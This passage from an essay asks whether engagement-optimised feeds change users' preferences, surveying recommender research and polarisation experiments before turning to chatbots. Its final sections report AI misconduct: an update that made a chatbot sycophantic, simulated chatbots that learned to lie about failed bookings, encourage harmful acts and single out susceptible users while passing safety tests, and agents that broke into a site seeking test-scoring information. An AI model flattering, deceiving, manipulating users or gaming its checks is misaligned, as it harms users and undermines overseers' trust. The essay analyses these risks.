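Many people doubt that a feed could change anyone's preferences enough to make the strategy worthwhile. The worked example assumes that a single video has a 20% chance of changing someone permanently, which is surely far too high. With a discount factor of 0.95, showing the shifting item is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 1.8%. With a factor of 0.99, which gives more weight to future engagement, the threshold falls to about one in 300. But if the real chance is one in a million, even an algorithm that optimised over thousands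 of items would get more engagement by showing people what they already like.

A related objection is that the gain might exist but be too small to detect. Suppose a video permanently narrows the tastes of one viewer in 1,000. The average click rate then rises from 50% to 50.03%. Distinguishing a rise that small from chance would take about 44 million independent observations in each of two groups. A large platform has that much data, but its algorithm would also have to trace the rise to one video among the thousands that each person saw. Engineers find this hard even when they set out to do it. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, who work on Pinterest's feeds, say in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) that data on whether users return are sparse, delayed and difficult to connect to particular recommendations.

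An algorithm could learn to change its users more easily if it could practise on accurate simulations of people. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, notes that the successes of reinforcement learning have depended on accurate simulators. Nobody has an accurate simulator of how a person's tastes develop over several years.

Extreme content may also win clicks immediately, in which case an algorithm would promote it without any plan to change users. A commenter makes this point in an online discussion of the video *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, and guesses that training would probably select the same algorithm even if extreme political content did not make people's views more predictable. Another participant thinks it doesn't matter whether the algorithm intends to radicalise people. The first commenter agrees that "intention" is unclear here,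 but says one can still ask whether training selected this algorithm partly because it changes users' preferences.

Suppose users in the worked example clicked on the shifting item 60% of the time instead of 40%. Even the short-horizon algorithm would then show it at every opportunity, and most users would soon have narrow tastes. This would not be user tampering, because the algorithm would show the same item even if the item had no effect on anyone's preferences. Someone who looked only at the users could not distinguish this from tampering. The sign of tampering is that an algorithm passes over items more likely to be clicked now in order to show ones that lead to more clicks later.

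The two problems also need different remedies. Shortening the algorithm's planning horizon would stop it from tampering with users, but would do nothing about content that gets clicks immediately. To address that, a company would have to reward the algorithm for something other than clicks.

This is probably the strongest objection to Russell's account of what has already happened. Polarised users are not evidence that an algorithm learned to polarise them. But the objection doesn't refute his argument about incentives, which becomes more relevant as feeds begin to optimise for engagement over longer periods.

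### How far ahead real feeds look

Most feeds seem to optimise only one step ahead. X's formula, for example, adds up the probabilities of the actions a user might take on a single post. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes traditional recommenders as "greedy one-step models" and reports that reinforcement learning remains rare in the largest systems. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) says much the same about the models that select candidate items for ranking.

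They also argue that in some well-known recommenders, such as OneRec, reinforcement learning mainly teaches one model to agree with another model's ranking and does not optimise long-term reward. A company's use of reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that its recommender optimises long-term reward.

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the clearest exceptions, Facebook's use of reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send to people's phones. The old system scored each notification by how likely the user was to click on it or respond in some other way. The new one estimated the long-term value of sending it and of dropping it, and sent it if sending was better by a large enough margin. Its reward increased with activity on Facebook and decreased slightly with each notification. A similar system for people who run Facebook pages learned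 from data spanning several weeks.

The notification system could only send or drop existing messages, so it had far less scope to change people's opinions than a feed that chooses among millions of videos. It might still have led people to check their phones more often. When Facebook tested it, it did no better than the old system at first, then outperformed it as it retrained every day on the results of its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues plausibly attribute this to better training data, but they do not report whether users' habits were also changing.

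YouTube used reinforcement learning to choose content. According to Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, YouTube designed a new algorithm called Reinforce to expand people's tastes so that they would spend more time on the site. Ditum quotes the Google researcher Minmin Chen as saying of it, "We can really lead the users towards a different state." Ditum treats this remark as sinister, but "state" is also a technical term in reinforcement learning for the situation in which an algorithm acts, which for a recommender is often little more than the user's recent history.

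More recent systems often plan within a single visit. Ben Ayed and colleagues, who work at Pinterest, trained an algorithm to maximise its total reward until the user leaves. In a test on a video platform, it increased the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.8%. Matveev and colleagues trained a music recommender with a discount factor of 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.625 in the worked example, but tested it only on recorded data. In both cases the reward stops at the end of the session, so the algorithm isn't rewarded for changing a user's tastes in ways that increase engagement only in later sessions. It could still learn to put someone in the mood for more of the same content during the current session.

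A few companies reward results that take longer to appear. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest system that learns from whether people come back to a saved post within a week. The paper reports that clicks on posts that people came back to rose by about 1% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses reinforcement learning to increase the long-term value of the relationship between viewers and the people whose videos they watch. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that in a test on a fifth of Kuaishou's users, watch time rose by 0.131% and the share of users who came back each week rose by 0.021%. The paper calls even a gain of 0.02% in weekly return highly significant at Kuaishou's scale.

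These small effects suggest that current methods can't easily make ordinary users much more loyal, though a company with hundreds of millions of users has good reason to keep looking for more effective methods.

Pinterest has also found a way to train its recommender for later results without reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour during a visit that predicts whether someone will become a regular user. People who saved posts or explored several topics in depth were more likely to become regular users, while those who skimmed many topics were less likely to, once the researchers allowed for how much each person had seen. They then trained the ordinary ranking models to favour posts that lead to the behaviour that predicts regular use. Pinterest now uses this method in its home feed, related posts, search and notifications. Most of the gains they report are below half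 a percent.

One of these rewards works against the narrowing that Russell describes. It doubles the weight of training examples in which someone engages with a post unlike their established interests. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Pinterest uses this reward because it expects people with more interests to keep coming back. Like YouTube's attempt to expand tastes, this is evidence that engagement can give a company a reason to change its users, but that the change won't necessarily be towards narrower or more extreme tastes.

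### Retraining and testing

A feed can also change people in ways that nobody planned, because companies keep retraining it. Each new version learns from users whom the previous version has already influenced. If a feed shows someone more football, and they come to like football more, the next version will show them even more. Over many versions, this loop can change a person a lot, even though each version is trained only to get the next click, not to change the person over time.

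That changes when a company chooses between versions by their long-term results. Suppose engineers test two versions of a feed, neither of which looks beyond the next item, on users with broad tastes who each see 20 items a day. Version A shows only the usual items and gets 10 clicks a day. Version B happens to end each day with the shifting item from the worked example, so it starts slightly behind, at 9.9 clicks. By the eighth day, about 79% of B's users have narrow tastes, and B is getting nearly 15 clicks a day from the average user. Engineers who go by the results for the whole month will keep B, even though nobody set out to change users' tastes.

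The engineers in this example act as the outer loop in Krueger's experiments, and real companies do choose between versions in this way. Wang and colleagues first tried a penalty for posts that people open and leave within a second. The overall results for the home feed looked good, but over a longer period occasional users became less active, so the team adjusted the penalty and tested it again for a month. The longer test probably helped users here, because it revealed a problem that didn't show in the early results. But the same test would also have favoured a version that made people more dependent on the site.

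This kind of selection is much cruder than the strategies in the simulations. Engineers compare a limited number of versions, and each version treats millions of people by the same rules. They could happen to find a feed that makes the average person use it a little more habitually, but they are unlikely to find a plan for polarising each person in turn. A company could weaken the effect further by moving every user to a different version each day, much as Krueger and colleagues moved their algorithms around. But then it could not tell which version makes people come back, which is often the purpose of the test.

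## What feed algorithms have been shown to do to people

Pinterest and Kuaishou run their tests mainly to find out whether people come back. Academics have run their own experiments to test whether feeds change people in other ways. A feed could change how long people spend on a platform, what they see there, what opinions they hold and what they want. One of these can change without the others. For example, someone may see twice as many angry posts as before without changing their opinions. Russell's argument is about what people want, which is the hardest of the four to measure.

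Most of the experiments compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. A chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline, because it favours accounts that post often. Some researchers have worked with the platforms, while others ask volunteers to install a browser extension that rearranges the feed on their computer before it appears. These extensions don't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling, so experiments that use them may understate what a platform could do.

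### Time spent

Algorithmic feeds hold people's attention. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) moved a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there.

Hostile posts can keep people on social media longer. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide rude, disrespectful or hostile posts at random on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. According to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), 742 people took part for six weeks in the summer of 2022. Those who saw fewer hostile posts spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements. A company that hides such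 posts can therefore expect to lose some money, at least at first.

The loss may be small, however, or absent on some platforms. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 Americans for six months around the 2024 election. One algorithm moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults down, and another added news from 95 credible outlets. On average across the five algorithms, people spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. These figures cover only time on a computer.

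The result for X is evidence that feeds don't capture attention perfectly. A group of academics who were trying to make politics less bitter increased the time people spent on X, which would have been impossible if X's own algorithm had already maximized it.

### Compulsive use

Heavy use is compulsive, rather than simply enjoyable, when people would rather spend less time on something and fail to. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song looked for this in about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to cut down on social media for a few weeks. These people kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a self-reinforcing habit. Other participants received a tool for limiting their own screen time in advance, which people with perfect self-control would not need, and it reduced their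 use substantially.

The three economists estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their model of how habits form, and it covers the apps as a whole. Messages from friends and notifications can also create a habit, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the compulsion comes from the way an algorithm orders posts.

Allcott, Gentzkow and others had earlier paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They spent more time offline, including with friends and family. They knew less about the news and reported slightly greater well-being, and many used Facebook less afterwards. Since they lost so little by giving it up, most of these people hardly depended on Facebook. But the experiment included only people willing to quit for the money offered, so it probably missed those who would have found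 quitting hardest.

Courts and regulators have begun to treat compulsive use as a fault in the product. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The Commission objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised feed. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, including children, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spend on the app at night. TikTok rejected the findings. A company can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission makes a final decision.

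In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, but not how many other children the platforms had harmed. It also didn't have to separate the effect of the feed algorithm from that of other causes, such as endless scrolling, which would remain if the feed were chronological. The verdict supports the claim that platforms can make some people dependent, but it provides little evidence about whether an algorithm learned to do so.

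### What people see

There is strong evidence that feeds change what people see, but this is almost true by definition, since a feed's purpose is to select what people see. The useful findings are about the direction of the change.

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build their own, and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. A feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it.

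People who used the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also became worse at judging what others found acceptable. They underestimated how inappropriate other people thought toxic posts were, and the researchers hadn't expected the error to go in that direction. But their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. Brady concludes that ranking by engagement "shapes the informational environment more reliably than it shapes individual actions", at least over two months.

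The third feed reduced the influence of people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result might differ elsewhere.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that Twitter's algorithm gave more prominence to emotional posts that were hostile to the other side than a chronological feed did. Users said these posts made them feel worse.

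For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as tolerance, humility and pleasure, and scored the posts in each person's two feeds for the same values. Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow tended to match their values, while the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to clash with them.

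The clash comes mainly from replies. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they often reply to object. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet they seemed to influence the algorithm more than any other kind. This can happen because X's formula gives a reply a weight of 5 and a like a weight of 0.5. If a user writes seven replies for every 93 likes, the replies have a total weight of 35 and the likes 46.5, so replies make up 7% of the user's interactions but 43% of the total weight.

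The researchers write in Fast Company Middle East that the clash was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, and that Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused the clash. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave the idea some support when he posted on X that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of "ragebait". He added that giving this part a fifteenfold boost for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

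Algorithms don't always make feeds worse. People whom Guess and colleagues moved to chronological feeds saw more untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram, which means Meta's algorithms had been keeping some of it away. But on Facebook, they saw less uncivil content. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that public debate overstates both how much harmful content the average person sees and how far algorithms are responsible for it.

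### Opinions

Until recently, the best experiments suggested that feed algorithms had no effect on political attitudes. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarizes experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 election. They made feeds chronological, removed reshared posts, or showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes.

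In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that these experiments had started too late, because the participants had already spent years with the algorithm. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. About three-quarters of the people in the new study had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had switched it off. The researchers could therefore test the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

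The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stick to it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people finished the study. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved an index of their opinions about policy and current news to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would move someone from the exact middle to the right of about 55% of people. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on opinions. The table gives the average results for three of the questions.

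| Opinion at the end of the study | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

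Neither change affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel about their own party than the other one. Most of the shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions barely changed, though the sample was too small to be sure that the groups differed. The algorithm also made X more engaging. Of those who switched to it, 82% were using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

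To find out why opinions moved, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some of the participants would see in each feed. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the algorithmic one. The share of posts from political activists was higher in the algorithmic feed, at 27% compared with 22%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% and liberal ones from 32% to 33%, so the algorithmic feed still had about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones.

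People followed some of the accounts that the algorithm showed them. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched it on followed conservative accounts, compared with 8% of those who hadn't. If those who had switched it on had gone back to their chronological feeds, those feeds would have contained 60% more conservative posts than the feeds of people who had never left. Switching the algorithm off does not undo this, because people still follow the accounts it showed them.

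This may help to explain the earlier results from Meta. If an algorithm has already changed people's opinions, the change may last after the algorithm is switched off, so an experiment that only switches it off could miss the effect. But nobody has shown that this happened on Facebook. Its algorithm may have had little effect on opinions in the first place, and that kind of experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

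The table also shows that people who had the algorithm for only seven weeks ended up with much the same opinions as people who had used it all along. This suggests that the effect comes early and then levels off, because if the algorithm kept pushing users to the right at the same rate, the long-term users would be much further right than the newcomers. This is some evidence against the idea that a feed can move people's opinions without limit, given enough time. It is weak evidence, since people had chosen their original feeds rather than being randomly assigned them, and X's algorithm had changed over the years.

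The result for switching the algorithm on rests on about 1,200 people who, unlike most users, had turned it off. They were slightly older than the other participants and more likely to have a degree. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these kinds of differences and got similar results, but acknowledge that people who like to control their feed might also react differently to an algorithm. The study also covers only one platform in one summer. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform, so Musk's politics are not needed to explain the direction of the shift.

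Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the changes in opinion may be a by-product of the algorithm promoting whatever engages people. In his view, the engaging political content happened to be conservative in this case, and the same kind of algorithm could push people to the left in another country.

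### Hostility to the other party

Changing where certain posts appear in a feed can make people like the other party less, although X's algorithm did not have this effect on Gauthier's participants. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X, during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to check the political posts in each person's feed for eight warning signs, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to any compromise, and counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

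The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers left everyone's feed alone for the first three. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds and added hostile posts to another's. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed the same. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

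*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Either result alone could fairly easily be a fluke, since chance would produce a difference at least that large about 3.5% of the time. But two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which makes luck a much less likely explanation. Democrats and Republicans reacted in similar ways.

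Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, by about four or five points out of 100, but this effect was no longer detectable by the end of the experiment. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension changing their experience of X. That matters for domination as well as for influence, because people can't object to a change they don't know about.

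Accounts of the effect on engagement differ, though any change was small. The 2024 version found no significant change in time spent or in how often people liked or shared posts. According to ScienceBlog, the published paper reports that people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, but liked a slightly higher share of the posts they saw.

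Stray and colleagues tested whether a longer treatment would have a larger effect. After up to six months, their alternative algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Their full index of polarization, which also covers whether people would be comfortable with friends from the other party, fell by 0.027 standard deviations. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. They also became slightly more trusting of others in general, but no less supportive of political violence and no better informed.

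This result is less certain than Piccardi's. Only three of the ten planned outcomes changed significantly. If the outcomes were independent and the algorithms had no effect, at least one would still appear significant about 40% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 were in the final analysis, and the last survey received only 3,739 responses. However, all five algorithms reduced polarization in the raw estimates, and those who dropped out didn't differ significantly from those who stayed.

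### How large the effects are

Researchers often equate Piccardi's two degrees with about three years of change in American politics, as Chenyan Jia, who helped lead the study, does in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*. The comparison is correct, but it makes the effect sound larger than it is. Someone who moves from 30 degrees to 32 still dislikes the other party. Two degrees equals three years of change only because feelings towards the other party have cooled slowly. On Stray's figures, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties has widened by roughly 0.6 degrees a year over four decades.

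Small effects on individuals can matter in a large population. In Gauthier's experiment, the algorithm raised the share of people who found the investigations into Trump unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points. If it had the same effect on a million similar users, 55,000 more would hold that opinion. That could be enough to change the result of a close vote on an issue, although the experiment didn't measure votes and found no change in party loyalty.

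Leaving a platform seems to have political effects too. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In a later study, deactivation before the 2020 election reduced support for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. These experiments removed everything on the platform, including arguments with relatives, so they don't isolate the algorithm's effect.

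The field experiments suggest that a platform's owner has some power over what users believe, but much less than the popular idea of mind control implies. Piccardi's results also suggest that the owner could do more than the present algorithm does. The reranking had a clear aim and worked within a week, and most participants noticed nothing. An owner who wanted to make one party's supporters more hostile could apply the same method to everyone at once, including on their phones. It is uncertain how much further that would move people. Stray's six-month experiment did not produce a noticeably larger effect than Piccardi's seven-day one, although the two used different algorithms and measured slightly different things.

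### What people want

The experiments offer much less evidence that feeds change what people want. The closest evidence in Gauthier's study comes from the question about policy priorities. Someone who now thinks the government should deal with immigration before healthcare wants something different from the government, but they may care about the same things as before and have just read more about immigration. The new accounts people followed are ambiguous for the same reason. A person who starts following a conservative activist may have acquired a taste for such posts, or may always have had it and not come across the activist before.

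Habit is a better candidate for how apps change what people want. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that using an app today makes someone want to use it more tomorrow. If so, the app has changed what that person wants, but the change is towards more of the same activity and doesn't require new values or political views.

Epstein's findings suggest that people's values are fairly resistant to their feeds. The participants were active users of X, and the algorithm had been amplifying posts that clashed with their values. If feeds could easily change people's values to fit the content, that gap should have closed, but it remained, and the accounts people chose to follow still reflected what they said they cared about. Nobody measured the participants' values before they joined X, however, so a slow or partial change could have gone unseen. People can also act on their values when given control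 over their feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which users could set how much weight their feed gave to each value. The resulting feeds matched the users' own values and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds.

None of these experiments tested Russell's prediction that feeds make people more predictable. Some results bear on it indirectly, and most of those count against it. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a feed that had learned to exploit polarization pushed left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right. X's algorithm, by contrast, moved opinions only to the right, hardly affected Democrats and did not change hostility between the parties. Republicans who moved further right might have become easier to predict, but Gauthier and colleagues did not check this.

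The feedback loop that Epstein and colleagues describe looks more like Russell's story, because a user's angry replies bring more posts that provoke angry replies. But this can happen without the algorithm changing anyone, as long as it can predict which subjects a particular person will argue about. If Bier is right that a new weight in the formula removed most of the ragebait, the cause was probably a system that overvalued the next reply, rather than one that had learned to make users angrier over several months.

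A direct test would need two groups of users, one with a feed trained to maximise engagement over months and one with a feed trained to maximise only the next click. After six months, the researchers would show both groups the same randomly chosen posts and see whose clicks a model could predict more accurately. The posts would have to be the same because a feed that has learned a user's tastes will predict their clicks better even if the user hasn't changed. If people who had used the long-horizon feed were more predictable, the researchers would also have to check whether that feed had, early on, skipped posts they were likely to click in order to make them more predictable. A browser extension could measure the clicks, but only the platform has records of which posts its algorithm skipped.

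## Whether chatbots and agents are under the same pressure

X has published the formula that ranks its feed. Chatbot companies train on a mixture of rewards and say much less about it, so outsiders have to infer much of it from mistakes, experiments and business models. Engagement or approval could shape a chatbot if the company trains it on users' ratings, chooses between versions by how often people come back, sells advertisements, or sells companionship, which depends on the user's attachment.

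### Ratings and product tests

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. ChatGPT validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of why an update made its model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

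A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer as

total = main reward + w × thumbs reward,

where w is the weight on users' ratings. Someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0.5 from the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer gets 0.8 and 0.9. Without the thumbs reward, honesty wins by 0.2. The flattering answer gains 0.4w from the ratings, so it wins once w is above 0.5. Users' ratings can therefore change the model's behaviour even when they count for much less than the main reward.

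OpenAI's product tests did not catch the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update. Before a release, the company gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test at this stage measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the users seemed to like it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the matter, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

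The episode is good evidence that rewarding a widely used chatbot for users' approval can push it towards flattery, even if nobody rewards it for time spent. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report how much each change contributed. The company noticed within days because the flattery was so obvious. A smaller shift towards flattery might have pleased the test users just as much and stayed in the product. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good.

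### Training that singles out susceptible users

A few months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on ratings could produce worse behavior than flattery, including manipulation and deception. The researchers took a small language model that had already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

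In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but its booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. They approved if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them.

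Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues also tried making only 2% of the simulated users susceptible. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. It picked them out from clues in their background, even when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose ordinary users approve of good advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while for susceptible users the figures are 40% and 90%. If 2% of users are susceptible, the three possible policies earn these approval rates:

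- good advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 79.2%
- encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 11.6%
- encouragement for susceptible users only: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 80.2%

Targeting scores one percentage point higher. A company looking at the average would see a slight improvement and have no reason to suspect that the chatbot was harming one user in fifty.

The safeguards the researchers tried worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.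 On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than it had before training.

These experiments involved no real users, and the researchers designed the settings to reward manipulation. The results show that training on ratings can teach a chatbot to manipulate people, but not how often this happens in products. They also show that a chatbot can learn to do this without planning far ahead, since most of the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding results over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse.

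Later work has found similar trade-offs with other rewards. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. When the models wrote social media posts, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. *RLNVR* (2025), which describes training a language model on engagement scores, warns that using engagement alone may teach the model to write clickbait, and recommends adding separate scores for quality.

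The GPT-4o update partly confirms these findings outside the laboratory, because real people gave the ratings. But OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out particular users, so the evidence for the most alarming part of Williams's result still comes from simulations.

### How chatbots earn money

ChatGPT earns money from both advertisements and subscriptions, which give the company different incentives. Suppose a reply costs one cent in computing and an advertisement next to it brings in two cents. Each extra reply then makes a cent of profit, so the company gains from longer conversations.

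A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same amount however much they talk. If they get 300 replies a month, the company spends $3 on them and keeps $17. If they get 1,500, it spends $15 and keeps $5. The company does best if subscribers get what they need quickly and then renew.

But the need for renewals brings back some of the pressure. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months and brings in $170 in profit at 300 replies a month. Suppose a more captivating version doubles the number of replies and halves the cancellation rate. Monthly profit would fall to $14 per subscriber, but the average subscriber would stay for 20 months and bring in $280. The company couldn't tell from its accounts whether people stayed because the chatbot had become more useful or because they had become attached to it.

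Companion apps have the most direct reason to encourage attachment. They offer characters to talk to as friends, partners or people in a story, so a user who loses interest in the relationship has little reason to keep the app. According to Neuroscience News, Character.AI, one of the largest, has warned people trying to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love we shared".

General-purpose chatbots face this pressure too, because people don't use only these apps for company. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through products such as ChatGPT. They also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for "relationship-seeking" behaviour,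 such as expressing emotions and showing a personal interest in the user. This behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on ratings could have caused the trend, but developers may also have made their models warmer on purpose.

Business customers put different pressure on AI developers. An insurance company that buys a chatbot to process claims wants correct decisions and short handling times, and gains nothing if its staff enjoy the conversation. Flattering the user also does less to win the contract, because someone else is paying. But some business customers have less healthy incentives. A companion app that rents its language model from a larger company, for example, wants its users to stay.

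The large companies deny that they optimise for attention. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements, it said it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The following month, Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of advertisements and rely on subscriptions and business contracts. Its researchers say the reward model they use for Claude is trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI published a list of what it rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules, and whether users like them.

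These statements are probably sincere, but they only describe the companies' aims. OpenAI's written rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the sycophantic update.

### Rewards for correct results

Much of the training of current models, especially agents, involves no user to flatter, because it rewards results that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

Williams's booking example shows how much the source of the reward matters. The chatbot learned to lie because its reward came from a user who couldn't see whether the booking had succeeded. If the same chatbot, doing the same job, had been rewarded based on the airline's own records, lying would have earned it nothing.

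A model trained on checkable rewards can learn to cheat the check. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about how their test was scored. That is dangerous, but in a different way from learning to hold someone's attention. Many questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether to leave their husband, also have no checkable answer, so developers still need people or other models to judge the responses.

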